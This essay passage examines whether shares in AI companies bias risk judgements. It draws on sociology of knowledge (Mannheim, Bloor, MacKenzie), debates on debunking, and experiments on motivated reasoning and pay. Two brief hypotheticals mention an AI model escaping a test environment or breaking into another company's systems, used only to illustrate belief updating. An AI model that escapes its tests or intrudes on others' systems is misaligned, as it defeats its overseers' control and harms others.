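Mannheim still hoped that the "relatively unattached intelligentsia", a term he took from the sociologist Alfred Weber, could combine the partial views into a wider one. Intellectuals come from different classes, and their education exposes them to rival outlooks, so he expected them to be less confined to one outlook than a landowner or a factory worker.

Critics on the left and the right objected that Mannheim had exempted intellectuals from his theory without justification. Lukács asked why the thought of floating intellectuals should no longer be tied to their situation. Karl Popper remarked in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) that it was hard not to apply the theory to the people who proposed it, and that it looked like an expression of the interest of a particular group of intellectuals. The American sociologist Robert Merton compared such attempts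 to escape relativism to Baron Münchhausen pulling himself out of a swamp by his own whiskers.

One reply is that Mannheim wrote "relatively", and the claim that intellectuals are somewhat less confined than others is modest enough to be true. Another is that the unattached intelligentsia served Mannheim more as a norm than as a description, as Heeren (1971) argued. Mannheim thought such a stratum existed, but his opinion of what it could do changed radically over his career, after great optimism in 1929. On this reading, researchers should expose themselves to rival views, and they can't use the idea to claim authority just because they have a degree.

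Popper's solution seems better. He thought scientific objectivity comes from public criticism rather than the impartiality of individual scientists. He imagined a Robinson Crusoe who builds laboratories on his island and works out a large body of physics alone. Even if all of it were correct, it would not be science as we know it, because nobody but Crusoe could check his results and correct his prejudices. But biased scientists can produce objective science as long as rivals with other biases can test their claims.

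If Popper is right, the secrecy of AI companies should worry us more than their researchers' shares. A researcher with $10 million in equity can publish an experiment that a hostile professor can repeat. But when the evidence comes from an unreleased model, most of the people who can examine it work for its developer and so have a stake in the company. Giving outside evaluators full access would help even if the developer's employees remained as biased as before.

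### Groups other than classes

For Mannheim, class was only one of the positions that shape thought. *The Problem of Generations* (Mannheim, 1928) compares class with generation and calls both "locations". A class location is a place in the economic and power structure, and people have it whether or not they know or admit it. A generation shares a location in history. People can leave a class by rising or falling, but they can't change when they were born.

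On this account, every location rules out many possible experiences and makes some ways of thinking more likely than others. Even in the Catholic Middle Ages, when doctrine was uniform, clerics, knights and monks saw the world differently. To show what generations add, Mannheim imagined a society in which one generation lived forever and none followed it. In our own society, new people keep meeting the inherited culture for the first time, which he called "fresh contact". He said that adults also experience it when they emigrate, move from the country to a town, or rise into another class, and that their thinking often changes visibly.

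Researchers who trained when neural networks kept disappointing people might discount any prediction of rapid progress, having heard so many, while those who arrived after chatbots could pass professional examinations might find slow progress hard to imagine. Neither expectation depends on owning shares, but people who joined a successful company early usually received more equity than later arrivals. A survey that compared large shareholders with small ones would therefore also be comparing earlier recruits with later ones.

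Fresh contact creates a similar difficulty. A professor who joins an AI company gets shares, new colleagues and access to unreleased models at about the same time. If her risk estimate changes during the following year, any of the three might be the cause. Comparing her with a colleague who joined on only a cash salary, or with a visiting researcher who had the same access and colleagues but no shares, would help isolate the effect of the shares.

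People who share a social location can still disagree. Docupedia's *Generation, Generationality, Generational Research* sets out Mannheim's three terms. Generation status comes with the date of birth, generation as an actuality involves taking part in the same events, and a generation unit consists of people who respond to those events in the same way. One generation can contain opposed units, such as the young German romantics and young German liberals after the Napoleonic wars, who were Mannheim's example. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun spent years defending the same unfashionable research and received the same prize for it, but LeCun dismisses the danger that alarms the other two. In Mannheim's terms they belong to opposed generation units, but his theory does not explain why they disagree.

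### Where a belief came from and whether it is true

Proving that an executive is calm about AI because of his shares would not show that AI is dangerous. Philosophers use the term "genetic fallacy" for judging a belief true or false merely from its origin. But origins can still be relevant. If I believe a bridge is sound because an engineer told me, and the engineer turns out to have been guessing, I should become less confident.

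Mannheim argued in a 1931 article, included in the English edition of *Ideology and Utopia*, that tracing a view to a social position neither refutes it nor leaves it untouched. Doing so "particularizes" the view by showing the limits within which it may hold. For example, an engineer's confidence that her team can fix whatever goes wrong may be well founded for faults that appear in testing but not for those that appear only after release. This approach is useful for assessing broad outlooks, but it provides no measure of how far to revise a probability.

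*You just believe that because* (White, 2010) begins with a case in which the cause of a belief also justifies it. White believes that his friend Tom has a baby boy because he remembers that the child's name is Owen. Similarly, an executive who says he is calm because he has watched AI systems fail at simple tasks is citing a ground that others can examine. If he owns shares, they may cause his calm, but they are not a reason for anyone to think AI is safe, and he would be unlikely to offer them as one.

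Pointing to a cause of a belief that isn't a reason for it does not discredit the belief, because every belief has such causes. *When and Why People Deem Explanations "Debunking"* quotes a newspaper headline about a woman who thinks she believes in God when "it's just a chemical reaction", but her belief that Paris is in France is a chemical reaction too. The paper contrasts this with what the philosopher Shaun Nichols calls process debunking, which rejects a belief as unjustified because a defective process, such as wishful thinking, produced it. A critic of the executive therefore needs evidence that his shares distorted his judgement, beyond the fact that he owns them.

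White was also sceptical of the thought "I would have believed otherwise if I had been somewhere else". The best-known example comes from G. A. Cohen, who noticed that philosophers trained at Oxford in his day tended to accept a certain distinction about meaning, while those trained at Harvard tended to reject it. He suspected that he would have rejected it too had he gone to Harvard. In White's view, much of the force of such a discovery comes from the disagreement it reveals. Equally able people considered the same question and reached the other answer, which would be a reason for doubt even if nobody knew what caused either opinion. By this reasoning, an optimistic developer should perhaps be more troubled by Hinton's opinion than by the fact that he owns shares himself.

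When we rely on someone's word, we can say roughly how much a bias should matter. Suppose I think it equally likely that some danger is small or large. A neutral expert calls it small 75 per cent of the time when it really is small and 25 per cent of the time when it is large. If she calls it small, I should become 75 per cent confident that it is. An expert with a great deal of stock would call it small 99 per cent of the time when it is small and 90 per cent of the time when it is large. His saying so should raise my confidence only to about 52 per cent:

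0.99 / (0.99 + 0.90) ≈ 0.52

If I had thought he was neutral and then learned about his stock, I should lower my estimate from 75 per cent back to 52. I should not go below 50, because his bias makes his word nearly useless as evidence but doesn't make it evidence for the opposite.

Testimony against interest can be better evidence than testimony from someone with no interest. This same shareholder would call the danger large ten times as often when it was large as when it was not, so if he calls it large, I should become about 91 per cent confident that it is. If the neutral expert had said it, I should be 75 per cent confident.

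All of this assumes that we know whether alarm or reassurance is more profitable. If alarm attracted investors, the same reasoning would make a shareholder's warning weaker evidence and his reassurance stronger evidence. Critics disagree about which of these describes AI companies, so nobody can say with confidence which way to correct for a founder's bias. It seems best to give less weight to what founders say in either direction and more weight to arguments and experiments that others can check, though a company's financial stake may still affect which experiments it runs and which results it publishes.

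### Bringing natural science in

Mannheim exempted the "exact" sciences from his theory. He contrasted them with political knowledge, which he thought inseparable from interest and motivation, in a passage that E-International Relations' *Karl Mannheim's Sociology of Political Knowledge* uses as its epigraph. If he was right to exempt them, his theory would apply to opinions about AI policy, but perhaps not to technical claims about how neural networks learn.

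In the 1970s, a group at Edinburgh University abandoned Mannheim's exemption for mathematics and natural science. The sociologist David Bloor said in *Knowledge and Social Imagery* (1976) that Mannheim had lost his nerve when he came to these subjects. *Scientific Rationality and the "Even Stronger Program"* places the Edinburgh group among scholars who look for the influence of large social factors on science, in contrast to those who study how people produce knowledge day by day in the laboratory. Shapin (1995), in *Here and Everywhere*, noted how strongly the group's work had engaged historians and philosophers.

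Bloor held that a sociologist of science should look for the causes of beliefs, study true and false beliefs impartially, explain both by the same types of cause, and accept that the same method applies to sociology. The third requirement, his symmetry rule, forbids historians to say that the winners of a dispute believed what they did because it was true while the losers were prejudiced. Bloor accepted that beliefs also have non-social causes, so a historian can follow the rule and still say that experience influenced both sides.

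The philosopher Larry Laudan objected that people reach some beliefs by weighing evidence carefully and others by wishful thinking, and that these are different processes. If so, there is no reason to insist that both kinds of belief have the same type of cause. This objection is strong when we know who reasoned well, but weaker during a dispute, because each side thinks it is the one that weighed the evidence.

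Pessimists about AI risk often attribute optimists' views to their shares and their own views to arguments, while optimists say that pessimists read too much science fiction. Under Bloor's rule, anyone who asks how an optimist's shares affected his judgement must also ask how a pessimist's friends, training and employer affected hers. The answers may be very different, and the rule does not imply that the two views are equally likely to be true.

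### A quarrel over a number

Donald MacKenzie's *Statistical Theory and Social Interests* (1978) is probably the best case for explaining technical beliefs by interests. It concerns a quarrel between the statistician Karl Pearson and his former assistant George Udny Yule over how to measure the association between two things that come in categories, such as whether someone was vaccinated and whether they survived. The quarrel began around 1900 and became bitter just before the First World War.

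Take an invented table of 100 pairs of brothers whom teachers have rated bright or dull:

| | Younger brother bright | Younger brother dull |
|---|---|---|
| Elder brother bright | 40 | 10 |
| Elder brother dull | 10 | 40 |

Yule's coefficient, Q, uses only the four counts. He multiplied the two numbers on one diagonal, subtracted the product of the other two, and divided by the sum of the products:

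Q = (40 × 40 − 10 × 10) / (40 × 40 + 10 × 10) ≈ 0.88

Pearson assumed that brightness is a continuous quantity, like height, and that "bright" and "dull" are divisions of a bell-shaped distribution. He then looked for the correlation between the hidden quantities that would produce the table, which is about 0.81 in this case. Another coefficient, which Yule proposed in 1912, gives 0.60. All of these numbers are arithmetically correct, and the table alone does not establish which is the right measure of how much the brothers resemble each other.

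Yule thought Pearson's assumption absurd for many kinds of data. He pointed out that people who have died of smallpox are all equally dead. Pearson and his colleague David Heron replied that Yule's methods would do serious damage to statistics.

MacKenzie explained the difference by what each man needed a coefficient to do. Pearson was committed to eugenics, the programme of improving a population by influencing who has children, and wanted to show that mental ability is inherited as strongly as height. Ability, unlike height, could then only be sorted into categories, so he needed a coefficient for categories that was comparable with an ordinary correlation. Using his own coefficient, he reported that brothers and sisters resembled each other about as much in mind as in body. Yule, who had no such aim, worked on various practical questions, including vaccination, and was content with measures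 that assumed less.

MacKenzie then connected eugenics with the social interests of the professional middle class, whose claim to status rested on ability and education rather than on land or capital. A theory that ranked people by inherited ability put professionals near the top. This argument is less convincing than his first. Pearson's writings show what he wanted the coefficient for, but many professionals rejected eugenics, including Yule, who also made his living from his expertise. Class may help explain why eugenics attracted support, but it explains much less about why Pearson and Yule disagreed.

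Pearson's goal affected which measure he found sensible, and the measure then affected what he found. Neither step requires anyone to have lied or sought personal gain. The same thing could happen with risk estimates. Someone who must decide whether to spend a grant on AI or on pandemics needs a probability of extinction for each, however rough. Someone who studies unfair lending software can count the people refused loans, and may doubt that p(doom) is a meaningful quantity, much as Yule doubted that there were degrees of being dead. Studies of how equity affects opinion should therefore examine which questions developers think worth answering, as well as their answers.

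### Are interests facts or accusations?

In 1981, the sociologist Steve Woolgar criticized the use of interests to explain scientists' beliefs in *Interests and Explanation in the Social Study of Science*. He said the Edinburgh sociologists treated scientific facts as things that scientists construct, but treated interests as if they were simply there to be found. Sociologists infer interests from what people say and do, and then use those interests to explain the same words and actions. Scientists also attribute interests to one another in their disputes. Woolgar wanted sociologists to study how people make such attributions and persuade others to accept them, instead of making their own.

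Part of this describes the AI dispute well. When Sacks says that Anthropic wants regulatory capture, and Anthropic says that it wants safety, each is giving an account of the company's interest in order to win an argument. Knowing who owns which shares doesn't settle which account is right. A sociologist who picked one and treated it as the cause of the company's statements would be taking a side in the dispute.

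Barry Barnes and MacKenzie answered in the same journal that year. Barnes, another member of the Edinburgh group, argued that inferring a cause from its effects is normal in any science, and that explanations need not be certain to be worth having. Studying how people talk about interests does not explain why they came to think as they did. MacKenzie denied trying to deduce individuals' beliefs from their interests by a general law. He had proposed a historical explanation, which further evidence about Pearson and Yule could support or overturn.

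Their replies succeed when there is evidence of the interest apart from the belief it is supposed to explain, such as Pearson's work on eugenics or a contract showing how many shares an employee will receive. Woolgar's criticism defeats the explanation when the only evidence that someone has an interest in alarm about AI is that he is alarmed.

Ylikoski (2001), in the philosophy dissertation *Understanding Interests and Causal Explanation*, thought that Woolgar and many other critics had misunderstood interest explanations. But he put much of the blame on the sociologists, who often left unclear what they were trying to explain. In his view, an explanation answers why one thing happened instead of another, and it must identify a mechanism that made the difference. By that standard, "Why is Huang calm about AI?" is incomplete. It could mean why he is calm instead of alarmed, which is about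 his belief, and his shares may or may not be part of the answer. It could also mean why he says so in interviews instead of keeping quiet, which is about his conduct, and running a company that sells AI chips may be enough to explain that.

Ylikoski also defended a rule he called the Leibniz principle. If a factor explains an outcome in one case, it can't explain an incompatible outcome in a similar case. By this rule, a critic can't attribute both Huang's reassurance and Amodei's alarm to a wish to sell AI without showing that some difference between their businesses produced the difference in opinion.

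## Laboratory experiments on payment and belief

Engels admitted that he and Marx had neglected to explain how people's economic position shapes their ideas. Psychologists and economists have since described how a wish can alter a belief. They have tested this by randomly assigning people a reason to prefer one answer to another, so that selection can't explain any resulting difference in belief. The experiments show fairly clearly that taking a side or dreading a loss changes private beliefs. They provide much weaker evidence that more money changes beliefs more.

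### How a wish alters a belief

*The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) distinguishes two goals that people can have when they reason. Someone with an accuracy goal, such as a juror who will have to defend her verdict, wants the right answer and uses the methods she considers most appropriate. Someone with a directional goal, such as the defendant's mother, wants a particular answer and uses the methods most likely to produce it.

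Kunda argued that people who want to reach a conclusion try to build a case for it that would convince a dispassionate observer, and accept it only if they succeed. Their wish affects which memories and rules of reasoning they use. A student who hopes to do well at university recalls more of her successes than her failures, and may come up with a theory about why her personality suits academic work. Everything she recalls may be true. She doesn't notice that a different hope would have brought different memories to mind, so she feels that she has been objective.

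An engineer with shares in an AI company could likewise recall every failed prediction of disaster and every fault her team has repaired. She would find it harder to stay calm if her own model broke into another company's systems, because she would have to explain away the break-in. But wishful thinking could easily influence her estimate of the probability of extinction, since nobody has a record of past extinctions to check it against.

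### A model with numbers

The model below is only an illustration, and nobody has measured its quantities in AI developers. Let p be the risk estimate that the evidence supports and q the estimate that a person actually holds, both in percentage points. Each point by which she lowers q gives her an amount of comfort, v. Being wrong has a cost, which depends on c and on the square of her error, so small errors cost almost nothing and large ones cost a lot. Her total is

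−vq − (c/2)(q − p)²

She does best at the point where the comfort from lowering q a little further equals the extra cost of the error. That happens when v = c(p − q), which gives

q = p − v/c

If the evidence supports 20 per cent and v/c is 8 points, her estimate is 12 per cent. With v = 8 and c = 1, her total is −160 if she believes 20 per cent, −128 at 12 per cent, and −160 again at 4 per cent, where the penalty for error equals the comfort gained. She doesn't do this calculation, but many small choices about what to read and remember might lead her to the estimate the formula gives.

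The cost c can be small even when the danger is enormous. Suppose she is one of several thousand employees. Her mistake hardly affects what the company builds, so it hardly affects the chance of a disaster, and if the disaster happens she will die whether or not she expected it. She loses only what she would have gained by making different choices for herself. If c is half as large, the gap between p and q doubles to 16 points, and she puts the risk at 4 per cent. A chief executive who decides whether to release a model has more influence, so his error could harm him more. But if he thinks a rival would release a similar model anyway, stopping alone may be pointless, and his error also changes little.

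Shares account for only part of v, because people without shares also prefer not to expect to die. If fear of death lowers everyone's estimate from 20 per cent to 14, and a large shareholding lowers it by another 2 points, the shareholder says 12 per cent and her colleague without shares says 14. Both estimates are too low, and the shares explain only the two-point difference between them. For someone whose career depends on the danger being large, v could be negative, which would push q above p.

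The model predicts that the bias will grow when people have more to gain from the comfortable belief and shrink when someone pays them to be accurate. Experiments have not supported either prediction well.

### Denial inside an organisation

A person's colleagues can also affect how painful the truth is. *Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) models groups whose members feel pleasure or dread when they think about their future and can choose how to interpret and recall public news about it. In the model, one member's denial of bad news makes the others more likely to deny it too if that denial harms them, and less likely if it benefits them.

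Suppose a warning suggests that my company's product is dangerous. If my colleagues ignore the warning and I will suffer for their mistake, the truth is worse for me because they are adding to the danger, so I have more reason to ignore the warning too. If I stood to benefit from their mistake, the truth would be easier to face. Bénabou called this principle "Mutually Assured Delusion". It doesn't depend on private information, so two groups can receive the same news and settle into opposite views of it.

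In the simpler model above, v might depend on what everyone else believes. Suppose v/c is 4 points at a company where colleagues take the warning seriously and 12 points at one where they don't. If p is 20 per cent, an employee of the first company puts the probability at 16 per cent and an employee of the second puts it at 8 per cent, though they have the same evidence and the same shares.

Bénabou's model also implies that beliefs spread from leaders to subordinates. This makes sense if a chief executive's mistakes hurt an employee more than the employee's mistakes hurt the chief executive. Equity would strengthen the effect, because it ties an employee's wealth to what her colleagues do. A contractor who can take her fee and leave tomorrow has less reason to share their illusions than an employee who must wait three years for her shares to vest.

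If this is right, where someone works will predict her view of AI risk better than how many shares she owns. Anthropic's leaders speak openly about existential risk, which should make it easier for their employees to believe in it. The model also allows for the opposite of denial, a collective resignation in which people stop trying because everyone around them has given up. Bénabou's argument is theoretical, however, and the experiments below mostly study people alone or in pairs.

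### Learning one's side before seeing the evidence

In a well-known experiment, Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues asked pairs of people to negotiate over a lawsuit (*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, 1995). One played a motorcyclist suing for $100,000 after an accident, and the other played the driver of the car. Both read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case, and both knew this. Each then said what settlement would be fair and guessed what a judge had awarded. Some learned which side they were on before reading the testimony, and others only afterwards.

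*Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) compares such studies and reports that, in a sample of 94, the two sides' ideas of a fair settlement were about $26,000 further apart when people knew their roles before reading. Their guesses about the judge were about $25,500 further apart, even though the experimenters paid for accuracy. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the experiment on computers and again found that fewer pairs settled when they knew their roles first. The effects on beliefs were still sizeable, but roughly half as large as in the original.

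Most of the bias must have entered while people were reading, since everyone knew their role by the time they answered. Kunda describes a matching result from experiments by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. People who were told they would have to justify their judgements to others were less biased, but only if they were told before they saw the information. So it may matter whether a researcher accepted an AI company's shares before or after she first studied the arguments about extinction, and surveys could easily ask about this.

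The bias was also easy to remove. The legal scholar Spamann (2024) reports that Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) eliminated it by having participants list the weaknesses of their own case before negotiating. If a short list was enough, the participants can't have been very determined to believe in their case, and had probably just not looked for its flaws.

Stark and Milyavsky summarise earlier research in which law students and practising lawyers were, on average, similarly overconfident when representing a client. The evidence is less clear for practising lawyers because, as Spamann notes, they partly choose which side to work for.

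### Does the size of the payment matter?

In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) used three experiments to try to separate the effect of money from the effect of working for someone. The first used 139 professional auditors, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. They read five difficult accounting cases, imagining that either the firm or an outside investor had hired them. They approved the firm's accounts 29 per cent of the time when they imagined working for the firm and 21 per cent when they imagined working for the investor. Their own valuations were also more favourable to the firm when they imagined working for it, but the difference was too small to rule out chance.

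In the second experiment, 112 people took part in groups of four, each with a buyer, a seller and an adviser for each side. They all read the same information about a company for sale. The advisers reported to their clients and then gave the experimenter a private valuation. They earned an extra $3 if their private figure was within $3 million of $14 million, the value a panel of professors had settled on. The sellers' advisers still gave an average of $17.6 million, and the buyers' advisers $9.8 million.

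The experimenters also varied how they paid the advisers. Some got a flat $9. Others got $3 plus 50 cents for every $1 million by which the price favoured their client, or $3 plus up to $10 in further business if the client chose to award it. Advisers hoping for further business were less likely to endorse the client's valuation without changes in their reports (17 per cent did, compared with about half of the others), and two thirds of the changes they suggested made the valuation more extreme. But the kind of payment had no significant effect on the advisers' private valuations. Money seems to have led advisers to make strategic statements more than it changed what they thought, while being on someone's side led to motivated reasoning.

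With 56 advisers divided among three payment schemes and two sides, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of pay, and 50 cents is a small incentive. But the third experiment makes the conclusion more believable. Every adviser got a flat $9, so none gained anything by favouring the client, and the sellers' advisers still gave private valuations about $5 million higher than the buyers' advisers did.

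The advisers knew that their role had influenced them, but not by how much. In the second experiment, the buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their valuations by an average of $0.13 million, but their valuations were $4.2 million below the panel's. In the third, 57 per cent of the advisers bet that their valuations were within $1.5 million of the panel's, but only 25 per cent were. A developer who says he has allowed for his conflict of interest may therefore be sincere but badly wrong about how much allowance he needs to make.

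Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman suggest that payment may even make people less likely to change a belief, because those who did something for the money can explain their behaviour to themselves that way. The idea goes back to a 1959 experiment by Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith, in which people told others that a boring task was enjoyable. On a scale from −5 to 5, those who got $1 for saying so later rated the task 1.8 points more interesting than unpaid participants did, while those who got $20 rated it only 0.4 points higher. Each comparison included only 40 people. If the effect carries over to AI, a researcher who turned down better pay elsewhere has more need to believe that the work is good than a colleague with an enormous grant of shares, who can admit that the work frightens her and that she wants the money.

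Experiments on financial advice found larger effects of money. Gneezy and colleagues (2020) told 900 online workers that they would earn a commission if a client bought a particular asset. Those who learned this before reviewing the assets were about 34 percentage points more likely than those who learned it afterwards to think that the client would prefer that asset. They earned nothing for being right about this. In a study by Chen and Gesche (2017) with 99 participants, people who had earned a commission for recommending an asset were later 17 points more likely to choose it for themselves. They were risking their own money, so they were probably not just saying what the experimenter wanted to hear. The studies varied whether people earned a commission or when they learned about it, but not its size, so they show that a payment can influence belief but not that a larger payment influences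 it more.

### Arguing a position in public

Schwardmann and colleagues studied the question outside the laboratory, at four international debating competitions. The organisers randomly assigned debaters to argue for or against a motion, on subjects such as freedom of movement in the European Union and the regulation of large technology companies, and gave them 15 minutes to prepare. Just before the debate began, 473 debaters estimated the probability that certain factual statements were true. They also estimated how likely their side was to win the parallel debates in other rooms, where their own skill would make no difference. The researchers paid them for accurate answers.

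Before the assignment, the two sides held the same factual beliefs. Fifteen minutes later, debaters were about 7 percentage points more likely than their opponents to believe facts that helped their own side. Their confidence in a given side's chances differed by about 6 points. Before the debate, the side they were arguing had no clear effect on how they divided money between charities.

An hour of listening to the other side did not close these gaps. The debaters learned new opposing arguments, but neither gap changed by a statistically significant amount. The factual gap narrowed to 5 points and the confidence gap grew to 8. The next day, about 80 per cent of the factual gap remained. More experienced debaters were only about half as biased about facts as the others, but just as overconfident about their side. The competitions' expert judges predicted these effects fairly well, so debaters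 have this bias even though their community knows about it.

The following table compares effects on private beliefs in standard deviations, a measure of how much answers vary from person to person. The figures come from a comparison by Schwardmann and colleagues, which includes an earlier experiment by Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019). In that experiment, some people knew they would have to persuade others that they had done well on an intelligence test.

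| What differed between the groups | Belief or choice | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuit role known before or after reading | Fair settlement | 1.09 |
| The same, in the replication | Fair settlement | 0.65 |
| Commission known before or after reviewing assets | What the client would prefer | 1.52 |
| Commission or no commission | Asset chosen for oneself | 1.15 |
| Expecting to persuade others of one's test score | One's own test score | 0.31 |
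| Side in a debating competition | Facts that favour the side | 0.26 |
| Side in a debating competition | The side's chances of winning | 0.23 |

The debating study found an effect, averaged over all its measures, about a fifth as large as the earlier laboratory studies did. Schwardmann and colleagues suspect that the earlier effects were larger because journals preferred striking results and experimenters chose cases that left plenty of room for bias. The debating figures are therefore a better guide to what happens among experienced people who argue for a living. They are also not large, since a gap of 7 points puts each side about 3.5 points from a neutral person's position if both sides move equally.

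An AI executive who tells journalists, regulators and recruits every week that his company is handling the danger well has a role similar to the debaters'. He could come to believe it even if he had no shares, while an engineer with many shares who never discusses the subject might not. People paid by a campaign group to argue the opposite could be affected in the same way. Sincerity may also bring some reward, since debaters whose own beliefs happened to match their assigned side received higher scores.

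### Paying people to be right

At two of the competitions, the researchers randomly offered a prize of either €5 or €50 for accurate answers. If losing the prize were the only consequence of being wrong, the model given earlier would predict that the larger prize would reduce the bias to a tenth. The gap in factual beliefs was 7.5 points with the small prize and 8.1 with the large one. The gap in confidence fell from 9 points to 5, but a drop of that size could have been due to chance.

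One explanation is that the debaters thought they were being accurate, rather than trading accuracy for comfort. Schwardmann and colleagues found that debaters had put more effort into finding arguments for their own side, and that this partly explained the bias. The debaters seem not to have corrected for this uneven search. Paying people to report their beliefs accurately won't help if they think they already do.

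The fullest test of wishful thinking is *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024), which reports five experiments with 1,714 participants. Each participant saw a pattern on a screen and had to say which of two types it was. One type meant a one-in-three chance of a mild electric shock or, in most of the experiments, of losing money. Participants' answers could not affect whether this happened, so they did best by being accurate. They were less accurate when the pattern was the threatening type. They made more of these errors when the pattern was hard to read, which fits Kunda's view that wishful thinking needs some ambiguity in the evidence.

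In the first three experiments, raising the reward for a correct answer by a factor of up to 200 made people respond more slowly and say they were concentrating harder, but it did not reduce wishful thinking. Larger threatened losses made people more anxious but did not significantly increase wishful thinking. Both results count against models, including the one above, in which people adjust their beliefs to exactly what they stand to gain and lose by holding them.

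In the fourth experiment, participants could look for as long as they liked, and higher rewards did reduce wishful thinking among those who put in more effort and became more accurate. Rewards seem to help when extra effort can make the evidence clearer. Someone estimating how often an AI model gives dangerous instructions can run more tests, but a researcher offered a large reward for the correct probability of extinction may be able to do little more than think longer about the same evidence.

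### Good and bad financial news

The fifth experiment, with 600 people, described the money as either a possible loss or a possible gain. Participants showed wishful thinking about losses but were, if anything, pessimistic about gains.

This agrees with earlier work, much of which found no wishful thinking about money that people merely hoped to win. To test for it, researchers can ask someone how likely she is to win a prize, give her good or bad news that is only partly reliable, and ask again. If she starts at 50 per cent and the news is right two times out of three, then by the rules of probability she should rise to about 67 per cent after good news and fall to about 33 per cent after bad news. A wishful person might rise to 70 and fall only to 40. Barron (2021) found no such asymmetry. Coutts (2019) found evidence of wishful thinking in only one of three tasks, and higher rewards for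 accuracy did not reduce it. Engelmann and colleagues also cite unpublished 2011 work by Guy Mayraz that did find wishful thinking, but a later team could not replicate the result and found pessimism instead.

These null results matter for AI because they come closest to testing a purely financial stake. The participants had no client, no one to persuade and no reputation to protect. They only stood to win some money, and that wasn't enough to bias their beliefs reliably. In other experiments, people who became biased usually also had a side to argue or something to dread.

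Whether people see shares as a possible gain or a possible loss probably depends on how long they have owned them. A candidate considering a job offer sees a possible gain. An employee who has already thought about which house to buy with her shares may see a disaster, or a halt to AI development, as a threat to that house. The experiments suggest that the employee would be more biased. They also suggest that fear of the disaster itself might be enough to make people think it less likely, even if they own no shares.

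### Biased or only different?

In the 1970s, critics argued that researchers could explain every supposed case of motivated reasoning without appealing to motive. According to Kunda, they said people might reach flattering conclusions because those conclusions were more plausible given what they already believed. A similar argument continues among economists and psychologists. Some studies have claimed that people discount bad news about their own future, and critics have replied that unbiased updating could produce the same results.

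For example, two researchers both put the chance that advanced AI will be very dangerous at 20 per cent. They then read that a model has escaped from a test environment. The first thinks such a report has a 90 per cent chance of appearing if AI is very dangerous and a 30 per cent chance if it isn't, so she should raise her estimate to about 43 per cent:

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 0.43

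The second thinks that companies stage or exaggerate such episodes, and puts the two chances at 90 and 80 per cent, so he should end up at only 22 per cent. To her he looks like someone ignoring bad news, perhaps because of his shares, but he has followed the same rule as she has. We can't conclude that money has biased people from how far their beliefs move after an alarming event unless we also know how much they trusted the source beforehand and whether that trust was justified.

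Random assignment answers much of this objection. The two groups of debaters had the same average beliefs before the competition, and a draw decided who argued which side, so their earlier opinions can't explain the gap that followed. But the debaters may have moved toward their side because they wanted to believe it, or merely because they had spent 15 minutes thinking about it. Engelmann and colleagues' participants had no case to prepare, so their results are harder to explain without wishful thinking. The distinction affects the remedy for AI developers, because a developer who has heard only one side needs to study the other, but one who dreads the answer may still avoid it after studying both.

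### Fortunes held for years

The debaters' larger prize was €50, which is tiny compared with the fortunes in AI. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman found no effect of pay, but they compared only payments of a few dollars. A life-changing sum might affect beliefs even if small payments don't. It is equally possible that belonging to one side causes most of the bias, and that the amount of money matters little after that.

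Time could make the bias worse, since a founder may defend his company for a decade, surrounded by people he hired, while a debater drops her side after an hour. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, proposed a theory of "moral seduction" to explain why professionals are often unaware of how far conflicts of interest have compromised them. An experiment that ends the same afternoon can't show whether bias grows over years. But experience halved the debaters' bias about facts, and a founder gains experience over the years, along with repeated chances to see his predictions fail.

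The laboratory questions also had answers that experimenters could check, such as whether a fact was true or what a judge awarded, and they needed those answers to pay for accuracy. Nobody can check p(doom) this way. Wishful thinking was strongest where the evidence was ambiguous, so the experiments may understate its effect on risk estimates. However, a review of psychological studies by Krizan and Windschitl (2007), which Engelmann and colleagues cite, found that wishes affect people's predictions of what will happen but found no such effect on the probabilities they state. A developer might therefore give the same p(doom) as everyone else and still predict, when asked what will happen, that things will turn out fine.

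Participants in most of these experiments also knew which answer would suit them. The seller's adviser knew that a high price was good for the seller, and the debater knew which facts helped her side. If an AI founder can't tell whether alarm or reassurance would earn him more, wanting money doesn't push his reasoning in a clear direction, though wanting to survive still does.

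## Evidence from property, shares and jobs outside the laboratory

Outside the laboratory, some people have received a plot of land or a portfolio of shares by chance and kept it for weeks or years. Ownership changed some of their beliefs, but not always in line with their financial interest. In one trial, the change was at least as large among people who no longer held any shares.

People are not randomly assigned to careers in banking or software, so economists have compared insiders' statements with their actions in situations where the insiders would lose something by being wrong.

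### Squatters who became owners by luck

In 1981, about 1,800 landless families occupied wasteland on the outskirts of Buenos Aires. They thought it belonged to the state, but it was made up of thirteen tracts with different private owners. In 1984 the province passed a law to compensate the owners and give the land to the squatters. Eight owners accepted the money, and the families on their land received legal titles in 1989–91. Five went to court. One of them later gave in, but families on the other four tracts were still waiting for titles two decades after they arrived.

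The squatters could not have known which owners would sue, so who got a title was a matter of luck. Di Tella, Galiani and Schargrodsky (2007), in *The formation of beliefs*, used this to study whether ownership changes what people believe. In 2003 they surveyed 313 households that had arrived before the owners decided whether to sue. The percentages below come from their 2004 draft, *Property Rights and Beliefs*, which also reports a separate survey of 546 residents of Buenos Aires.

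| Belief | Squatters without title (122) | Squatters with title (191) | Buenos Aires residents (546) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One can succeed without the support of a large group | 32.2 | 43.9 | 44.0 |
| Money is important for happiness | 48.7 | 67.0 | 67.1 |
| Other people can be trusted | 29.5 | 41.3 | 47.6 |
| People who make an effort end up better off | 73.7 | 78.5 | 72.6 |

After the researchers allowed for differences between the families and their plots, the effects on the first two beliefs were clear and the effect on trust was borderline. The belief in effort did not change. With one point for each answer favourable to a market economy, families with titles scored 2.30 out of 4, which is 25 per cent more than the 1.84 scored by families without them. In the published article, the difference is 20 per cent.

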